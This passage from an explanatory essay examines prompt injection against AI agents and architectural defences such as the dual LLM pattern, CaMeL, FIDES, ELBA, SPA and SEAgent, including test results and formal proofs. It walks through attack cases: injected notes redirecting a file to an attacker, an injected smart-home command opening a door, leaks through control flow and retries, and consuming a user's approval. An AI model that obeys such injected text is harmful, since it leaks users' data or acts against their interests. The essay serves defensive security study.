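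*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives a hypothetical case that is harder to notice. A research group's agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared memory. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the memory and reveals unpublished work. Training the model to ignore strangers' instructions would not help, because the colleague's question was legitimate.

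### What training can achieve

Drake's original utility could copy DOESFILE every time Doe ran it, but injected text works only if the model follows it, and developers train models not to. The Frontier Model Forum describes reinforcement learning that teaches agents to prioritize security, and instruction hierarchies that determine which instructions take precedence when they conflict. Such safeguards have some effect, as when Deep Research refused Radware's first, direct requests. Training may also help where access rules can't. If Drake's line made the summary misleading instead of stealing a file, access rules wouldn't block it, because the agent would still be sending Bob a summary, as Doe had asked.

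Radware's researchers, however, kept revising their email until it succeeded every time in repeated tests. Ji and colleagues tested SecAlign, a method of training models to resist injection, in a simulated smart home. They combined the owner's request to read guests' messages with an attacker's instruction to open the front door, and found that the attack remained practical. This was a severe test because the attacker's instruction arrived together with the owner's request, not inside a separate document. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. These results show that attacks remain possible, but not how often they would succeed against current models in ordinary use.

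Even a very low success rate would differ from a guarantee. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in about 300. Sending 300 emails costs almost nothing. Attackers can also test different wordings on their own copy of a product and send only the one that works. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called 99% detection a failing grade because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

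Even if 1,000 independent test attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The result puts no upper bound on the success rate for kinds of attack that nobody tried.

Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can never provide a guarantee. If a system identifies commands from the text alone, they reason, it will have a nonzero probability of mistaking some outsider's text for a command. Their proof is only a sketch, and the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a nonzero probability could mean one mistake in a billion years. Their more persuasive point is that permission depends on the setting in which an agent works. Whether Drake may have the salary file is a fact about Doe's company, and an agent can't learn it from Drake's sentence, however well it reads. A mail service that accepts only approved recipients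 would refuse to send Drake the file regardless of what he wrote.

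## How CaMeL and related systems control what an agent does with data

An agent can read Drake's text without leaking Doe's files if ordinary software, not the language model, decides where data may go. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, fixes the agent's steps before it reads anything untrusted, then tags every value the agent handles. Other systems use related ideas with different compromises. In tests they block nearly all attacks, but with most of them the agent finishes far fewer ordinary tasks.

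### Two models and a gap between them

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an agent between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Between them sits a controller, an ordinary program that stores text in variables and tells the privileged model only their names. If Doe asks for a summary of his latest email, the process goes like this:

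1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email itself to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to Doe.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model that reads it can't call tools. Willison allowed an exception when that model only has to pick from a fixed list of categories, in which case the controller can check the answer and pass it on. He still called his solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

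The CaMeL paper describes a gap in the dual LLM pattern. Suppose Doe asks his agent to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the name and address from them. If Drake has edited the notes, he can make the quarantined model return his address instead of Bob's. The agent then follows the original plan but sends the document to Drake.

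### How CaMeL checks each call

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. For Doe's request, the program might be:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
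```

This resembles Karger's idea of working out a batch job's files before the job runs. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. It tags each value with its origin and the people who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. In the example policy Willison gives, if the user already trusts an address, the agent may send email to it without asking. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

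Suppose Drake has replaced Bob's address with his own, and named Doe's salary file as the document Bob wanted. The tags would be:

| Value | Origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | a file Drake can edit | Doe, Bob, Drake |
| Document name | the notes | Doe, Bob, Drake |
| Address | the notes | Doe, Bob, Drake |
| Salary file | Doe's storage, under a name from the notes | Doe |

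The interpreter stops at the last line of the program for two reasons. The address came from a file Drake can edit and is not an address Doe trusts, and Drake may not read the salary file. Either reason is enough to block the call, but the system needs both kinds of tag. If Drake had left Bob's address alone and changed only the document name, the call would pass the check on the recipient, and only a check on readers would keep the salary file from Bob. If Drake had named some other document that Bob may read, both checks would pass and Bob would get the wrong file.

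Drake's original attack, which placed a request for the salary file in the notes, fails earlier. Doe asked only for a summary, so the program has no step that opens the salary file.

CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, but unlike the capabilities that Hardy preferred, a CaMeL tag grants nothing to whoever holds the data. It stays with the data and limits where the data may go. The tag is closer to a mandatory label, since neither the generated program nor the text it reads can remove it. But CaMeL has a separate policy for each tool rather than a single rule like the \*-property. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that such policies can express more than a comparison of labels, but that security then depends on somebody writing every policy correctly.

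### Labelling everything the model has read

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label to the model's context, which is everything it has read so far. One part of the label lists who may read the information, and the other records whether it is trusted. When the agent combines $x$ and $y$, the result is trusted only if both are, and

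$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

One policy allows a tool with serious effects to run only if the call comes from a trusted context. Another allows the agent to send $x$ to a group of recipients $R$ only if $R \subseteq \text{readers}(x)$. The second policy is the Case Western reader rule applied to messages instead of files.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are $\{\text{Alex, Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex, Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$, so the system won't send a reply to Marco on its own.

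A context label can quickly make an agent useless, since one email from a stranger makes everything afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore hides a tool's result in a variable whenever reading it would make the label more restrictive. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it and accept the more restrictive label. If the quarantined model is limited to a yes-or-no answer, a policy may let the agent act on that answer, because one bit is too little to hold an instruction.

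Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with attacks planted in tool outputs. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding text was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

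Microsoft has since added experimental versions to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and to its Agent Framework for developers. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework treats a tool result without a label as untrusted but public by default. Treating the result as untrusted is cautious, but because it is also treated as public, the confidentiality check would not protect a secret if someone forgot to label the tool that returned it.

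### Letting the agent write its next program

ELBA, which Zhou and colleagues built in May 2026, relies on a programming language for much of the control. The agent writes programs in Haskell, whose types describe both what data a program handles and what it can do to the outside world. A type checker rejects any program that could do something the developer has not permitted. The model then gets the error message and tries again.

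A program in ELBA can start another agent, give it the data it has just read, and let it write the next program under the same restrictions or tighter ones. This lets the agent's steps depend on what it finds, which CaMeL prevents by separating planning from data. LIO, an existing Haskell library, tracks the data while the program runs. When an agent reads untrusted text, its privileges drop to those of the text's source, under a rule much like the one Willison and Bista discussed. A program can avoid restricting the main agent by having only a second agent read the text and return a sealed result.

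Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where 21 user tasks and 5 attacks make 105 pairs. The ranges below cover four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those in the last column also cover three ways of wording the attacks.

| System | Tasks completed, no attack (of 21) | Tasks completed under attack (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA, policies on | 8–10 | 40–52 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 4–6 | 22–30 |
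| ELBA, policies off | 14–18 | 78–93 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 13–17 | 55–84 |

With policies enabled, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but its runs took about three times as long. The two systems used different sets of policies, so the scores reflect differences in policy as well as design.

The scores are weak evidence about security, because every attack failed against both systems even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a model that always obeys the attacker. Whenever one of ELBA's agents received an attacker's text, the researchers deleted the agent's real task and left only the attacker's instructions. ELBA blocked the attack in all 735 runs for each model when its policies were on. Without them, up to 42% of attacks succeeded. This is better evidence for the policies than an ordinary benchmark score, since the result doesn't depend on a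 model's ability to spot attacks.

### Memory, and rules about paths

Labels also have to persist between requests. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember it, and the invoice contains an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice. Their system, SPA, published in August 2026, stores the invoice with its label and shows the planning model only a description of what it is, so Tuesday's plan can use the invoice without the planner reading it. When the plan retrieves the account number, the number still has the invoice's label, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects the number.

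SPA writes a complete plan before running any tool, then checks every branch of it. If the check fails, the planner can't try again, so it can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes.

On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, turning on SPA's label checks cut a small OpenAI model's completion rate from 53% to 29%. Attack success fell from 0.4% to zero in 949 attacked runs. In a version with several requests per task, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The security benefit is hard to judge because the attacks were so weak. Even when Girrens and Wang let the planner read stored data directly, with no label checks, only 0.6% of attacks worked. They acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests attacks through memory.

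SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, is explicitly a form of mandatory access control. It draws a graph of how information moves between agents, tools and databases, rather than labeling individual values, and checks paths through the graph against a set of policies. One policy blocks any path from an external tool with unfiltered output to a tool that can change something important. SEAgent stopped all the attacks in its tests, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as unprotected agents.

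SEAgent is less mandatory than the military systems were, however. If no policy matches an action, SEAgent allows it, so forgetting to write a policy can let a harmful action through. When a policy requires SEAgent to ask the user, the user can choose to allow the same pattern permanently, whereas Doe could not have given himself a permanent exception to the \*-property.

### What researchers have proved, and what they assumed

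Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove that a defence needs information from outside the model. Suppose an agent receives the same text twice, first from an author who has permission for the action it leads to, then from one who does not. A deterministic defence that sees only the text and the user's request has to make the same decision both times, so it either blocks a permitted action or allows a forbidden one. To decide correctly both times, it needs a record of who wrote the text.

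Their own system allows an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission for that action. They prove that the system never exceeds anyone's permissions as long as it checks every action against current permissions and records everyone who influenced the model. The second condition is hard to meet because the record must include people who affected the agent's choice of steps as well as those who supplied data. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will finish its work.

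Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's method of tracking labels satisfies explicit secrecy, which roughly means that an agent can't copy secret data directly to a place where an outsider may read it. But an outsider might still learn something from which steps the agent takes. If the agent emails Drake only when Doe's salary is above a certain amount, Drake can learn something about the salary even from a blank email. Noninterference would prevent this too, because it requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on a secret. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would rule out nearly all outgoing messages once an agent had read anything secret.

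Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, nevertheless prove a form of noninterference for agents written in their own small language, LLMbda. The result covers agents that generate and run code, but it doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. They wrote the proof in Lean, which checks every step by computer, and it applies to the same interpreter that calls the language model.

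CaMeL has two known leaks. In a simplified example of the first, a program sets a flag to true and changes it to false only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. A later step can then send an email if the flag is true, which reveals that the balance is high. The second leak occurs because CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Drake would find these leaks hard to exploit because he doesn't write the program, but they are still exceptions to what CaMeL's tags can guarantee.

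Noninterference also rules out disclosures the user wants, such as a calendar assistant telling people when Doe is free. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares an agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan but never obeys injected text. The agent is secure if an injection can't reveal any difference between secrets that the attacker couldn't also detect by sending the copy ordinary input. Dongol proves that this holds for every fixed plan if the system permanently withdraws all the tools an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the moment the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret, and that the attacker can't time the agent's steps. An agent that does nothing also meets this definition, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

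### The price of control

These systems have the most trouble with requests whose steps depend on what the agent reads. If Doe says "do the tasks due today on my to-do list", no model can write the whole program before seeing the list. In CaMeL and SPA, the program can include branches and loops planned in advance, but it can't handle a task the planner didn't provide for. FIDES and ELBA can read the list and plan again, but they must then work under a more restrictive label. That restriction seems right if strangers can add items to the list, but unnecessary if only Doe can.

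Microsoft admits that labels can spread too far. Once an untrusted bug report enters an agent's context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless someone removes the report. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents the two-model design as a remedy, because it keeps untrusted data away from the planner. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling each field of a document separately, or raising the trust of a value after a specific check. Garby and colleagues found that policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. Some of that loss looks avoidable, because their own agent, with its protection always on, did about as well as CaMeL without the checks. It also resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

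Someone also has to write the policies. Ji and colleagues attacked a CaMeL agent whose owner had asked it to use an ID number from a recent message to let his daughter into the house. The attacker's text replaced the number, and the agent let in a stranger. A policy that accepts ID numbers only from trusted sources would have blocked this, but it would also have blocked the legitimate request if the daughter's message was untrusted. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he has trouble thinking through such policies. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt avoid a second set of rules by using an organisation's existing permissions, though those may be wrong too.

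When a policy can't settle a case, the system usually asks the user, which raises Karger's concern that people will say yes to everything. Microsoft's approach is to ask less often and more specifically. In its chat channel example, the agent can post without asking if its context is trusted or if every member may already read the content. Otherwise, it asks the user and identifies the people who would gain access to the content.

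Dongol shows that if Doe approves one use of the email tool, an injected call can use up that approval to send private data before the intended message goes out. Approving the exact message prevents this, but an attacker who can time the agent's steps may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

A label can't guarantee that a document is true. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Fixing the agent's plan in advance keeps a malicious calendar entry from changing the recipient, but the entry can still corrupt the schedule the agent sends. FIDES can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message, because otherwise an agent couldn't send anyone a summary of a web page.

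An attacker could also trick the user into leaking the data. In 2023 Willison imagined injected text that makes an assistant show the user a block of their private information in encoded form and suggest pasting it into a website to get a picture of a monkey. If the user does so, the user sends the data rather than the agent, so there is no tool call for a policy to check.
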